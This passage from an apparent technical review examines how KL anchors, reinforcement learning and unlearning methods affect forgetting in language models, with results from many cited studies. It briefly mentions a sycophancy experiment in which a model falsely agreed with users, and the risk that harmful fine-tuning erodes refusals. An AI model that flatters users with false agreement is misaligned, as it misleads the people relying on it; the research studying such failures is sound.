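Random anchors need a larger set. With 320 sequences, the worst loss on navigation was 14.6 percent for random tokens and 9.3 percent for real examples. With random tokens, the loss fell to 8.6 percent at 640 sequences and 3.5 percent at 1,280, then barely changed at 2,560. With real examples, it was 25.5, 14.1 and 13.3 percent at those three sizes. Kumar and colleagues describe the loss with real examples as having levelled off, but the jump to 25.5 percent looks more like variation between single runs. In a short test, limiting the random tokens to the 16,000 most common reduced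 retention by 9.5 points, while limiting them to the 1,000 most common did no harm. The theory doesn't explain this difference.

The penalty also helped outside reinforcement learning, though less than Kumar and colleagues state. They report that in ordinary fine-tuning on the medical task, it reduced the worst drop in score from 78.8 to 9.1 percent. But their results show the score for counting objects falling from 82.5 to 66.9 with the penalty, a drop of 19 percent.

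Kumar and colleagues expect random anchors to fail when learning the new task requires changing something that another ability uses. They recommend real examples for abilities close to the training task, which are most at risk. This matches the sycophancy experiment, in which only examples about greatest common divisors prevented false agreement on that subject. They didn't test whether random anchors preserve refusals or prevent emergent misalignment. Harmful fine-tuning data directly trains the model against good behaviour, so random text may protect that behaviour less well than it protects the ability to count objects.

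## Whether divergence from the original model predicts forgetting

An anchor term rests on the assumption that a model whose outputs stay close to the original's will keep its abilities. Shenfeld and colleagues went further and claimed that forward KL from the original model, measured only on the new task's inputs, predicts how much the model forgets outside that task. If this held generally, a developer could estimate the damage from a repair without testing the model's old abilities, which are too numerous to test. Later studies found a less regular relationship. They also suggest that a divergence can predict forgetting even when penalising that divergence does little to prevent forgetting.

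### Fine-tuning compared with reinforcement learning

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics problems, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. On each task they compared ordinary fine-tuning on example answers with reinforcement learning on the same prompts. The example answers came from DeepSeek-R1 for mathematics and from GPT-4o for chemistry. The reinforcement learning algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each prompt and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, and they used no KL penalty to keep the model close to the original.

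They trained dozens of models with different settings and tested them on six unrelated benchmarks, including instruction following, general knowledge and programming. Reinforcement learning improved the new task with almost no loss on the old ones. Fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task but lost much more on the old ones, especially when the new task was mathematics, where even small gains came with a sharp drop on the benchmarks. Larger Qwen models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, started from higher scores but faced the same trade-off when fine-tuned on chemistry.

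The pattern also appeared in OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model that controls a robot arm. The researchers trained it in simulation to pick up a can, then tested whether it could still open and close drawers. Fine-tuning on another model's successful movements damaged this older skill more than reinforcement learning did.

### A task with many right answers

Finding out what drives forgetting takes hundreds of training runs, so Shenfeld and colleagues built a small task called ParityMNIST. A network is given a picture of a handwritten digit and has to name any digit of the same parity, so for a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. They first trained a small network on this task and on recognising items of clothing, then continued with ParityMNIST alone and measured how much the network forgot about clothing.

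Networks can score perfectly on this task and still differ greatly from the original. Suppose the original network, shown a 4, gives each even digit a probability of 0.19 and each odd digit 0.01. Three ways of always being right have these reverse KL divergences from it:

| New answers to a picture of a 4 | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|
| Always 0 | 1.66 |
| 0 or 4, equally often | 0.97 |
| Each even digit with probability 0.2 | 0.05 |

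The first two match labelling schemes that the researchers used for fine-tuning. The third keeps the original's relative preferences among the correct answers, which makes it the closest distribution that never errs. They call this the oracle labelling. (They define it by forward KL, which is strictly infinite for any distribution that rules out an answer the original allows, but minimising the finite part gives the same labels.)

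Fine-tuning on the oracle labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The two arbitrary labelling schemes gave different trade-offs between learning and forgetting, but the runs fell on the same curve when forgetting was plotted against divergence from the original model. A network fine-tuned on the outputs of one trained by reinforcement learning also showed the same trade-off as that network. In this task, forgetting therefore depended on the distribution the network learned, not on the training algorithm.

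The researchers fitted a quadratic curve to predict forgetting from each of several measures. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve explains.

| Measure of change from the original | R² on ParityMNIST |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance between outputs | 0.80 |
| Squared-difference (L2) distance between outputs | 0.56 |
| Change in weights | 0.34–0.58 |
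| Change in activations | 0.52–0.55 |

Forward KL predicted forgetting in the language models with an R² of 0.71. The published figures for weights and activations cover only the toy task, so they can't be compared with this result. Forward KL's lead over reverse KL is too small to show which direction an anchor should use.

One of the weight measures scales each weight's change by that weight's Fisher information on the old task, as elastic weight consolidation does. Its weak fit (0.58) suggests that the weights had moved too far for the measure to approximate KL divergence, or that the diagonal of the Fisher matrix leaves out too much.

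Shenfeld and colleagues also tested the idea that reinforcement learning forgets less because it changes fewer weights. They found that it only seemed to change few weights because the 16-bit number format can't register very small updates. In 32 bits, the same training changed weights throughout the network, and the model performed identically.

### Why a model trained on its own answers stays close

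Rejection sampling means drawing answers from a model and discarding the failures. As in *ThinkSafe*'s argument for training on a model's own safe answers, the result is the closest distribution to the original that always succeeds. If the original succeeds with probability s, then for any distribution q that contains only successful answers,

KL(q ‖ original) = KL(q ‖ original's successes) − ln s

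where "original's successes" is the original distribution with the failures removed and the rest rescaled to sum to one. The first term is zero only when q equals that distribution, which leaves −ln s.

Reinforcement learning with a reward of 0 or 1 repeats a small version of this step. The model samples answers, training raises the probability of the successful ones, and the next samples come from the slightly changed model. Fine-tuning on answers from another source has no such tendency to stay close to the original model. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, in an idealised setting, the repeated steps converge to the closest always-successful distribution the model can represent. The proof requires a simpler family of distributions than neural networks produce. It also assumes that every distribution in the family gives every answer some probability. No such distribution can always succeed,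 so the result can hold only as a limit.

Another experiment on chemistry separated two features of reinforcement learning, sampling from the current model and training on wrong answers. Sampling from the model but training only on correct answers caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. Training on fixed pairs of right and wrong answers gave results like those of ordinary fine-tuning. Forgetting therefore seems to depend more on whether the training text comes from the current model than on whether it includes wrong answers.

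Training on text from the original model doesn't always prevent forgetting, however. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic. In one method, they sampled five answers to each prompt from the original model, discarded the wrong ones and fine-tuned on the rest for two epochs. Of all the distributions that always succeed, these answers come from the one closest to the original model. Yet a 1-billion-parameter Llama trained this way on general knowledge lost an average of 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 0.3 when trained with GRPO.

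Fine-tuning on the original model's answers uses only a few samples from its output distribution, and the model can drift away from that distribution while fitting them, as Thinking Machines found with Qwen3-32B. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, a lower learning rate reduced forgetting but also lowered the score on the new task. Generating new answers at the start of each epoch worked better, with little or no forgetting. A repair that fine-tunes on the original model's answers should generate new ones during training, or match the original model's full probabilities instead of a few sampled tokens.

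### Weaker correlations in other experiments

Chen and colleagues also tested the claim directly. They estimated the forward divergence from the original on 100 examples of each new task and compared it with the average loss on other tasks. Across 18 models, the Pearson correlation was 0.52, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. A straight line would explain only about 27 percent of the variation in that loss.

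Each cell below gives the loss in percentage points, followed by the divergence.

| Model | New task | Fine-tuned on original model's answers | Fine-tuned on larger model's answers | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1B | Instruction following | 6.9; 52.4 | 26.2; 61.1 | 1.6; 2.6 |
| | General knowledge | 34.6; 39.3 | 28.9; 48.4 | 0.3; 4.1 |
| | Countdown | 25.3; 796.7 | 24.2; 1254.7 | −0.6; 70.6 |
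| Qwen, 1.5B | Instruction following | 3.0; 25.0 | 6.2; 47.8 | 0.6; 1.5 |
| | General knowledge | 14.0; 3.0 | 11.9; 9.2 | 0.5; 0.4 |
| | Countdown | 19.5; 896.1 | 29.5; 846.6 | 0.9; 34.9 |

The pooled correlation of 0.52 understates the relationship within each task. Divergences on Countdown are often more than ten times larger than on the other tasks, probably because they add up over long answers, and pooling mixes these scales. Calculated separately from the same figures, the correlations are 0.75 for instruction following and 0.90 for both Countdown and general knowledge. A divergence of 70.6 on Countdown came with no forgetting, while one of 3.0 on general knowledge came with a 14-point loss, so no single threshold could be safe for every task.

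Within each task, divergence and forgetting agree mostly because GRPO always diverged least and forgot least. Between the two kinds of fine-tuning, the model that diverged further forgot more in only two of the six comparisons. Divergence on the new task is therefore good at separating gentle training from harsh training, but poor at ranking methods that both move the model far from the original.

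Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, trained models on documents containing new facts and measured how divergence from the original model on those documents correlated with losses in instruction following and mathematics. The documents came from two collections, KUP, which has 5,000 invented news articles that contradict facts the models had already learned, and BioASQ, which is biomedical.

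| Model | Documents | Instruction following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | News | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| | Biomedical | −0.54 | 0.39 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | News | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| | Biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

Three of the four biomedical correlations are negative; in those three, the models that diverged more tended to forget less. But each correlation comes from only six trained models, so it would have to exceed about 0.81 in magnitude to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, and none does. The biomedical documents also caused less forgetting, so noise could affect these correlations more. These results show that the relationship can't be assumed, but they are too imprecise to refute it.

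The same study found a stronger predictor of which abilities a model loses. Across seven benchmarks, the more an ability had improved during post-training (the instruction tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pre-training), the more it fell when the model learned the news articles. The correlation was between 0.83 and 0.98 for three models and 0.56 for a fourth, though noise in the post-trained model's score inflates it somewhat because both quantities include that score. A single average divergence can't identify which abilities are at risk. These results are a reason for developers to choose a calibration set that includes examples of skills the original model learned during post-training.

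A model may also be able to keep its abilities without keeping its outputs close to the original's. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions, then trained the fine-tuned model further with reinforcement learning. The final model kept more of its earlier abilities than the fine-tuned one, even though its outputs diverged more from the original's, here measured on the old tasks themselves. It also shared about 68 percent of the attention heads that the researchers had identified as important in the original, compared with 52 percent for the fine-tuned model. The result comes from one model, and the reinforcement learning followed fine-tuning, so it isn't a clean comparison of the two methods.

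### A bound that depends on old inputs

Divergence on old tasks can still guarantee something that divergence on the new task can't. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, prove that

change in average reward ≤ B × √(H × D ÷ 2)

The reward is for the old task. B is the largest possible difference between two rewards for the same prompt, which is 1 when answers are marked only right or wrong. H is the maximum response length in tokens. D is the forward KL per token from the earlier model to the changed one, averaged over the old task's prompts and the earlier model's responses to them.

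The proof first bounds the change in average reward by B times the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all responses. Pinsker's inequality then bounds this distance by the square root of half the KL divergence between the two distributions over responses. Finally, that divergence equals the sum of the divergences at each token, or H × D.

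The bound holds for any training method and assumes only a limited reward and a maximum response length, but it is very loose for long responses. To guarantee that accuracy falls by no more than 5 points on responses of up to 1,000 tokens, D would have to be below 0.000005 nats. Xin and colleagues measured a divergence of 0.004 nats after distilling a four-bit model. At that level the bound allows a change of 141 points, so it rules nothing out, yet their model kept nearly all its accuracy on most benchmarks. A small enough divergence on old inputs guarantees that an ability survives, but the ability can also survive a larger one, because many changes in wording leave the answer correct. The result from Rojas Nunez and colleagues is therefore compatible with the bound.

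The usual KL penalty in reinforcement learning doesn't provide this guarantee, because it averages over the new task's prompts. A model could match the original exactly on those prompts, making the penalty zero, and still answer every old prompt differently, making D large.

The two averages are linked only as far as the prompts overlap. Suppose the old task is translation and 1 percent of the new prompts are translation requests of the same kind. If the same model writes the text in both cases, D can be at most 100 times the average over new prompts, even if all the divergence falls on the translation requests. An average of 0.001 nats on the new prompts would then allow up to 0.1 nats on translation. If the new prompts contain no translation, their average doesn't limit D. The transfer coefficient in the theory behind Content-Free Anchoring describes the same problem.

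The direction of the KL penalty is a smaller obstacle, because total variation distance is symmetric. A similar bound therefore holds for reverse KL on text that the changed model generates, as long as the prompts come from the old task.

Luo and colleagues also challenge the idea that reinforcement learning causes little forgetting. They argue that earlier tests used old or narrow datasets, some of which the models may have seen in pre-training. They trained Qwen3-VL vision-language models on five datasets in sequence, all released between May and October 2025, covering medical images, navigation, geometry, puzzles and financial charts. The table gives average accuracy on the five tasks, measured just after training on each one and again after training on all five.

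| Model | Method | Just after training | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 62.8 | 40.3 |
| | GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 |
| | GRPO with KL penalty | 58.7 | 52.2 |
| | GSPO | 70.1 | 55.9 |
| | CPO | 69.7 | 67.3 |
| 2B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 57.5 | 35.3 |
| | GRPO | 55.9 | 44.3 |
| | GRPO with KL penalty | 48.8 | 42.3 |
| | GSPO | 64.7 | 49.9 |
| | CPO | 65.3 | 53.8 |

GSPO is a newer reinforcement learning algorithm. Models trained with either GRPO or GSPO lost 10 points or more over the sequence, so reinforcement learning can cause forgetting, though models trained with fine-tuning lost about twice as much as those trained with GRPO.

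The KL penalty on current prompts reduced forgetting in Luo and colleagues' experiments, although they conclude that it did not. It cut the fall in accuracy from about 11 points to 6.5 in both models. The larger model finished nearly 4 points higher with the penalty than without it, but the smaller model learned so much less from each task that it finished 2 points lower.

Their alternative, Continual Policy Optimization (CPO), needs no old prompts. After each task, it marks the weights that moved most in each weight matrix and penalises further changes to them during later tasks. Protecting these weights gave the 4-billion-parameter model a final accuracy of 67.3, compared with 56.2 for protecting a random set of the same size. Selecting the right weights can thus give strong protection, even though the total change in weights predicts forgetting poorly. CPO also kept divergence on earlier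 tasks far below GSPO's, in line with the bound. But CPO has to track earlier training to choose which weights to protect, and a developer repairing a finished model seldom has the checkpoints from before and after each stage.

### Predicting forgetting and preventing it

A longer training run or a higher learning rate increases both divergence on the new task and forgetting, so the two would correlate even if neither caused the other. The best evidence of a causal link is the ParityMNIST experiment with oracle labels, where training toward a target closer to the original model reduced forgetting. A KL penalty instead keeps the task's target and penalizes divergence from the original model, and its results are mixed.

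OpenAI encountered forgetting in 2022 when it used reinforcement learning from human feedback to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. The model got worse at some older tasks, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Training included a KL penalty, computed on users' prompts, for diverging from the fine-tuned model that reinforcement learning started from. Raising the penalty's coefficient from 0.02 to 2 didn't fully restore scores on two reading tests, SQuAD and DROP, and it sharply lowered the reward. Penalizing divergence from GPT-3 instead gave similar results. Mixing in ordinary training on GPT-3's pre-training text restored both scores with little loss of reward.

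This fits the bound, since pre-training text covered far more of what GPT-3 could do than users' prompts did. The loss also changed from KL divergence to next-token prediction, so the choice of text may not explain the whole difference. Marek and colleagues came closer to separating the two effects when they found that a KL anchor on text like the original training data removed most of the forgetting.

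Chen and colleagues removed the KL penalty from GRPO and found a similar balance of learning and forgetting in every case except the Llama models trained on instruction following. Shenfeld and colleagues also used no penalty in their language-model experiments, so the penalty can't explain why reinforcement learning caused so little forgetting in these two studies.

Padmanabhan and colleagues added a KL penalty with a weight of 0.1 to ordinary fine-tuning on the news articles. Each cell gives the scores of the original model, the fine-tuned model, and the model fine-tuned with the penalty, in that order.

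| Model | Instruction following | Mathematics | Programming | New facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 80.7 → 65.8 → 69.8 | 49.9 → 24.5 → 27.6 | 78.7 → 69.5 → 75.0 | 15.5 → 40.9 → 40.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 72.7 → 64.4 → 70.0 | 37.2 → 23.9 → 36.2 | 71.1 → 56.1 → 69.5 | 26.4 → 44.6 → 37.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 85.3 → 68.1 → 64.9 | 20.9 → 14.7 → 16.1 | 70.1 → 61.6 → 61.0 | 20.1 → 35.1 → 33.7 |

The penalty preserved nearly all of the smallest model's abilities, but the model learned about 40 percent less than it would have without the penalty. It recovered little of the larger Qwen model's mathematical ability and did almost nothing for Llama. All the experiments used the same penalty weight, so other values might have worked better.

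Their own method, Distillation via Split Contexts (DiSC), changes the target instead. The teacher, a frozen copy of the original model, is given the beginning of a document and predicts the next sentence. The student predicts the same sentence without that beginning, and training minimises the forward KL from the teacher to the student. Because the teacher's predictions reflect facts from the beginning of the document, matching them teaches the student those facts in the original model's style. The loss has no separate task term that would conflict with an anchor to the original model.

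The comparison used learning rates that limited the drop in instruction-following, mathematics and programming scores to about 5 points each. At those rates, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen scored 44.2 on the new facts with DiSC and 36.3 with ordinary fine-tuning. This suggests a way to design repairs when the original model behaves correctly if given extra instructions or information. A developer can use its outputs in that condition as the target, which removes much of the conflict between repair and anchor.

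### Forward and reverse KL in a simplified model

Fine-tuning on example answers causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, although their objectives might suggest the opposite. Fine-tuning minimises forward KL toward the distribution the answers came from, which makes the model cover everything in that distribution, while reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises a form of reverse KL. Chen and colleagues explored why fine-tuning forgets more using bell curves, where the ideal result had two peaks, one for old abilities and one for the new task.

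When the student was a single bell curve, forward KL preserved slightly more of the old peak than reverse KL. By the time the student had learned the new peak, its overlap with the old one had fallen by 0.64 with forward KL and 0.70 with reverse KL, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the student had two peaks, forward KL reduced the old overlap by 0.12, while reverse KL moved the second peak into place and left the first almost unchanged. The student also began to forget with reverse KL when the new task was far from anything it already produced.

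Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, turned this picture into theorems. Their student produces old outputs with probability β and new ones with probability 1 − β, and it can represent both kinds perfectly. If the two kinds never overlap, fitting only new data gives the loss

−ln(1 − β)

which is smallest when β is zero. The old behaviour disappears even though the student had it exactly right. They then consider reverse KL toward a target that contains a share α of old outputs:

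β ln(β ÷ α) + (1 − β) ln((1 − β) ÷ (1 − α))

This is smallest at β = α, so the student keeps the right share.

The contrast comes more from the targets than from the direction of the divergence, because only the second target contains the old behaviour. Forward KL toward that same target is also smallest at β = α. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan show this for replay, where a fraction of the training data is old and fitting the data by forward KL keeps exactly that fraction. Their theorem about reverse KL can't explain why reinforcement learning without a KL penalty forgets so little, since nothing then puts the old behaviour into the target.

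Learning the new behaviour can distort the old one as well as crowd it out, and reverse KL does have the advantage of limiting this distortion when the two are far apart. If the old part of the student is already correct, the pull on it shrinks at least as fast as exp(−δ² ÷ 8) as δ grows, where δ is the distance between the old and new peaks in standard deviations. This factor is 0.61 at δ = 2 and 0.01 at δ = 6. A repair should therefore disturb the abilities worth keeping less if it changes something very different from them.

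An anchor puts the old behaviour back into the training target. If the original produces only old outputs, adding a forward anchor to the loss on new data gives

−ln(1 − β) − λ ln β

which is smallest at β = λ ÷ (1 + λ). This is the formula for how much of an unwanted behaviour survives an anchored repair, with p equal to 1. Here the surviving share is the ability the developer wants to keep.

Unlike the simplified model, which has only one distribution, a language model has one for every prompt. So old and new answers compete this directly only when the anchor and the repair act on the same prompts, or when the language model doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of prompt.

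## Removing a capability the teacher still has

Unlearning is the attempt to remove particular knowledge, or a whole capability, from a trained model without harming the rest. The frozen original is a good teacher for the rest, but it still has whatever the developer wants to remove. So the developer divides the text. The forget set contains examples of what the model should lose, the retain set contains examples of what it should keep, and the training loss treats them differently:

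total loss = forget loss on the forget set + λ × retain loss on the retain set

When the retain loss is the KL divergence from the original model, it is an anchor term, and the retain set is its calibration set. Excluding the forget set from the anchor term avoids a direct conflict with the forget loss, though the two losses still compete because they update the same weights.

### Forget losses and the retain term

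The simplest forget loss is the ordinary next-token loss with its sign reversed, a method known as gradient ascent. This loss has no minimum. Cutting the probability of an answer the model should forget from 0.9 to 0.09 lowers the loss by 2.3 nats, and so does cutting it from one in a billion to one in ten billion, although the second change has no noticeable effect on the model's output. The retain term therefore has to counteract the forget loss for as long as training continues.

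Other forget losses have a natural stopping point. Maximum-entropy unlearning trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens on the forget set. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) compared it with gradient ascent in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, using a 100-million-parameter model that had learned English and Korean. They tried to remove the Korean, with ordinary next-token training on English as the retain term. Gradient ascent raised the loss on Korean from 3.5 to 35.1 nats per token. Guessing evenly among the 256,000 tokens in the vocabulary would give a loss of 12.5, so the model was giving the correct Korean tokens far less probability than chance. Maximum entropy raised the loss to 12.4. It also raised the English loss by less, 0.05 nats compared with 0.14 for gradient ascent.

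Researchers often compare unlearning methods on TOFU, a benchmark that Maini and colleagues released in 2024. *Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning* (2026) describes it as a set of 200 invented authors with 20 question-answer pairs each, from which a model must forget 1, 5 or 10 percent of the authors. Since the authors don't exist, a model can know about them only from being fine-tuned on TOFU. Researchers can therefore train a reference model on only the remaining authors to see how a model would behave after perfect unlearning.

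KL minimisation, one of TOFU's original baselines, combines gradient ascent on the forget set with a KL penalty for diverging from the original model on the retain set. The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) lists it among the older methods that consistently fall below the survey's threshold of 0.1 on TOFU.

The anchor may not be the main reason. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) reports results for several forget losses, each paired with a KL retain term, on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. The scores are percentages, and higher is better for both utility and forgetting.

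| Forget loss | Utility, 5% forgotten | Forgetting, 5% | Utility, 10% forgotten | Forgetting, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 36.3 | 0.0 | 54.4 | 1.9 |
| Negative preference optimization | 60.0 | 60.8 | 65.5 | 57.5 |
| Training to answer "I don't know" | 0.0 | 64.7 | 21.7 | 55.8 |
| Maximum entropy | 75.1 | 70.2 | 74.4 | 43.0 |
| Attention smoothing | 71.7 | 74.1 | 71.8 | 77.0 |

Negative preference optimization keeps only the half of the DPO loss that lowers the probability of a rejected answer. Attention smoothing is the paper's own method. Utility ranged from 0 to 75 percent with the same kind of anchor, so it depends heavily on the forget loss that the anchor opposes.

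The choice of retain term also matters. With a KL retain term, training the model to answer "I don't know" reduced utility to zero when it had to forget 5 percent of the authors, presumably because it gave that answer to other questions too. Replacing the KL term with another retain loss, called answer preservation, kept utility at 72.7 and lowered the forgetting score only from 64.7 to 60.9.

### Leakage at low divergence

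A student can stay very close to the right distribution on retained text and still reveal what it should have forgotten. Block, Mohri and colleagues (2026) analyse this in *Temper-Then-Tilt*. They treat the original model as a mixture:

original = (1 − γ) × retained distribution + γ × forgotten distribution

Here γ is the fraction of the data to be forgotten. Perfect unlearning would leave only the retained distribution, and the retain error is the forward KL divergence from that ideal to the student. An anchor term measures divergence from the original model instead, because the ideal model is unavailable, but the two models should make nearly the same predictions on retained text.

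Forward KL averages over text that the ideal model would generate, so what the student does on other text barely affects it. Suppose the forgotten material makes up 1 percent of the data and doesn't overlap with the rest. A student that has unlearned nothing gives every retained text 0.99 times the probability that the ideal model gives it, so its retain error is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats. A developer who looked only at this number might conclude that the unlearning had worked.

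Block and colleagues therefore add a forget error, the average difference between the ideal and actual probabilities on forgotten text. In this example, the retain error is 0.01 nats whether the forgotten material is spread evenly over 1,000 passages or is a single passage, such as a memorised record of one person. But the student writes each of the 1,000 passages once in 100,000 attempts, and the single passage once in 100.

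They prove a general version for a student that multiplies the original model's probabilities by a classifier's estimate that a text belongs to the retained data. If the classifier's loss is δ above the best possible,

retain error ≤ δ ÷ (1 − γ)

forget error ≤ peak × √(2δ ÷ (1 − γ))

where the peak is the highest density of the forgotten distribution. They also construct cases in which the forget error really does grow in proportion to the peak, so the dependence isn't an artefact of a loose proof. Highly specific, memorised text is the hardest to remove, and a low retain error gives no warning that it's still there.

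Their remedy flattens the original distribution before applying the classifier:

student ∝ original^(1 ÷ T) × classifier

Suppose the original model gives the answer to be forgotten a probability of 0.99 and a harmless alternative 0.01, while the classifier scores them 0.05 and 0.95. Without flattening (T = 1), the answer to be forgotten still gets 84 percent of the probability. With T = 2, it gets 34 percent. But flattening also distorts the distribution on everything else.

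The next table shows their TOFU results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, averaged over five runs. Forget quality is the p-value of a test comparing the student with a model trained without the forgotten authors, so a value near zero means the two clearly differ. Utility measures how closely generated answers match the correct answers to questions about retained authors, real authors and general facts.

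| Method | Forget quality, 5% | Utility, 5% | Forget quality, 10% | Utility, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.000 | 0.948 | 0.000 | 0.948 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 0.003 | 0.281 | 0.065 | 0.000 |
| UnDIAL | 0.016 | 0.653 | 0.000 | 0.927 |
| Negative preference optimization | 0.793 | 0.713 | 0.185 | 0.521 |
| SimNPO | 0.745 | 0.786 | 0.536 | 0.840 |
| Temper-then-tilt | 0.914 | 0.900 | 0.671 | 0.899 |

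UnDIAL trains the student by distillation from an adjusted version of the original model's outputs. When the student had to forget 10 percent of the authors, it preserved utility almost perfectly, but its forget quality was no better than the original model's.

Temper-then-tilt also shows that low divergence isn't necessary for good answers. With 5 percent of the authors forgotten, the average probability of a correct answer about the retained authors fell from 0.991 to 0.415, but the match between generated and correct answers fell only from 0.995 to 0.983. A KL anchor would have penalised this change heavily. The method filters the model's outputs and leaves the original weights untouched, so it suits a hosted service better than an open release, where anyone can run the model without the filter.

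### When other abilities share what is removed

Forgotten and retained material may depend on the same parts of the model, although the mixture above treats them as separable. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) study this problem for image generators in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*. They recorded a model's activations for many prompts and found that related concepts, such as horses and donkeys, occupy overlapping regions of activation space. Their overlap coefficient κ is the fraction of the target concept's region that other concepts share. They estimated it at 0.89 for dogs and 0.27 for castles.

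From this they derive a lower bound on collateral damage:

damage ≥ κ × (1 − ε) ÷ L

Damage is the average distance by which activations for other concepts move, and ε is the highest probability with which any prompt still produces the erased concept. The bound rests on two main assumptions:

- The probability that a concept appears in an image changes by at most L times the distance that the activations move. Making a near-certain horse disappear therefore requires a move of about (1 − ε) ÷ L.
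- Successful erasure moves every activation in the target's region by at least some minimum distance, whichever prompt produced it. A donkey prompt whose activation lies in the shared part of the region has to move too.

If κ is above zero, no method that satisfies these assumptions can erase a concept completely and leave all the others untouched. The second assumption is easier to doubt, because an edit could in principle detect the word "donkey" and leave that prompt unaffected. The proof also needs a regularity condition to turn an overlap in volume into a share of actual prompts. Wang and colleagues measured how far real edits spread when the target was horses. One method, TRUST, moved activations by an average of 15.8 for horses, 8.8 for related animals and 3.1 for unrelated concepts.

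Of thirteen unlearning methods tested on Stable Diffusion v1.4, none blocked more than 90 percent of direct requests for the erased concept while preserving more than 80 percent of neighbouring concepts. STEREO blocked 99.8 percent of direct requests but preserved only 18.0 percent of the neighbours. SEOT preserved 85.1 percent but blocked only 82.6 percent of direct requests, and prompts that hinted at the concept still produced it 24.5 percent of the time. STEREO shifted the activations of neighbouring concepts by 75.9 when the erased concept was castles and by 257.0 when it was dogs, almost in proportion to κ.

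These results cover everyday objects in image generators. The estimate of κ also depends on the step of image generation at which it is measured. For castles, it rises from 0.27 to 0.77 at an earlier step. The numbers can't be assumed to hold for language models, but the argument probably applies there too. Knowledge of how to culture a dangerous virus overlaps with knowledge of how to culture a harmless one. With such overlap, a retain term can only divide the damage between the retained abilities and the forgetting, and λ sets how much falls on the forgetting.

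Yoon, Jun and No (2026) go further in *Position*. They argue that "unlearning" should mean only deleting the influence of a specified set of training data, so that the result is nearly indistinguishable from a model retrained without that data. Under this definition, the model must also lose any benign skill to the extent that the retrained model would lack it.

One example is a developer who trains a model on mathematical reasoning copied without permission from another company's model, and later has to remove its influence. It wouldn't be enough for the developer's model to refuse to repeat the copied solutions, because the copied data might have made it better at mathematics in general. Training it to match its pre-deletion version on mathematics problems would preserve that improvement, which the deletion ought to remove. But if a fact in the deleted data also appears elsewhere in the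 training data, a model retrained without the deleted data would still know it, so correct unlearning should preserve it.

This argument is sound for deletions that privacy or copyright law requires. It is weaker for dangerous capabilities, where a developer wants to limit what the model can do and has no reason to give up harmless skills learned from the same text. Yoon and colleagues accept that goal but would call it suppression. The retrained model is the standard for deletion, but the original is a reasonable teacher of harmless skills when the aim is only suppression.

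### A fixed weight or a fixed limit

With a fixed λ, a developer finds out how much damage it allows only after training. Entesari, Hatami and colleagues (2025) propose setting the permitted damage in advance, in *Constrained Entropic Unlearning*. Their training minimises the forget loss on condition that

retain loss ≤ (1 + tolerance) × original model's retain loss

The algorithm still uses a λ, but adjusts it during training:

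new λ = max(0, λ + step size × (retain loss − limit))

If the original's retain loss is 2.0 nats and the tolerance is 5 percent, the limit is 2.1 nats. When the student's retain loss reaches 2.3, a step size of 0.5 raises λ by 0.1. When the loss drops to 2.06, λ falls by 0.02. If the student stays within the limit for long enough, λ reaches zero and training concentrates on forgetting. A fixed λ would keep pushing the retain loss down even when it was already within the limit, which can overfit the student to the retain set and slow the forgetting. Entesari and colleagues report that the method matched or beat existing ones on TOFU and on MUSE, a benchmark built from news articles and books.

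They limit cross-entropy, which can stay level while a model's distribution changes a great deal, as happened in quantization-aware training. A limit on KL divergence from the original model would be stricter. The developer would have to set it as an absolute number of nats, because the original's divergence from itself is zero and a percentage of zero would allow no change.

Khalafi, Ribeiro and Ding (2026) reverse the arrangement for image generators in *Unlearning in Diffusion Models*. They minimise the KL divergence from the original model and require the student to stay at least a set distance from each unwanted concept or image. With forward KL, the best student has a simple form:

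student ∝ original − α × forgotten distribution

For the mixture model in the previous example, choosing α = γ subtracts the forgotten 1 percent and leaves exactly the retained distribution.

Khalafi and colleagues point out that, under suitable conditions, every achievable limit corresponds to some fixed weight with the same optimum, so in theory a limit doesn't make a better trade-off possible. However, a limit is easier to choose because it specifies the desired result directly, and it helps most when there are several things to forget. They removed three memorised photographs from a face generator. The existing method gave each photograph the same weight, while theirs automatically gave more weight to those that were harder to remove. At the same level of forgetting, their method changed the model's other images less.

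A limit on utility loss can also make comparisons between methods fairer. *Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning* considers only versions of each model that keep at least 95 percent of the original's utility, then picks the one that forgets best. But a limit on average utility can still allow a large loss in one ability, such as the loss in counting that Kumar and colleagues found.

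### Matching an oracle that never saw the data

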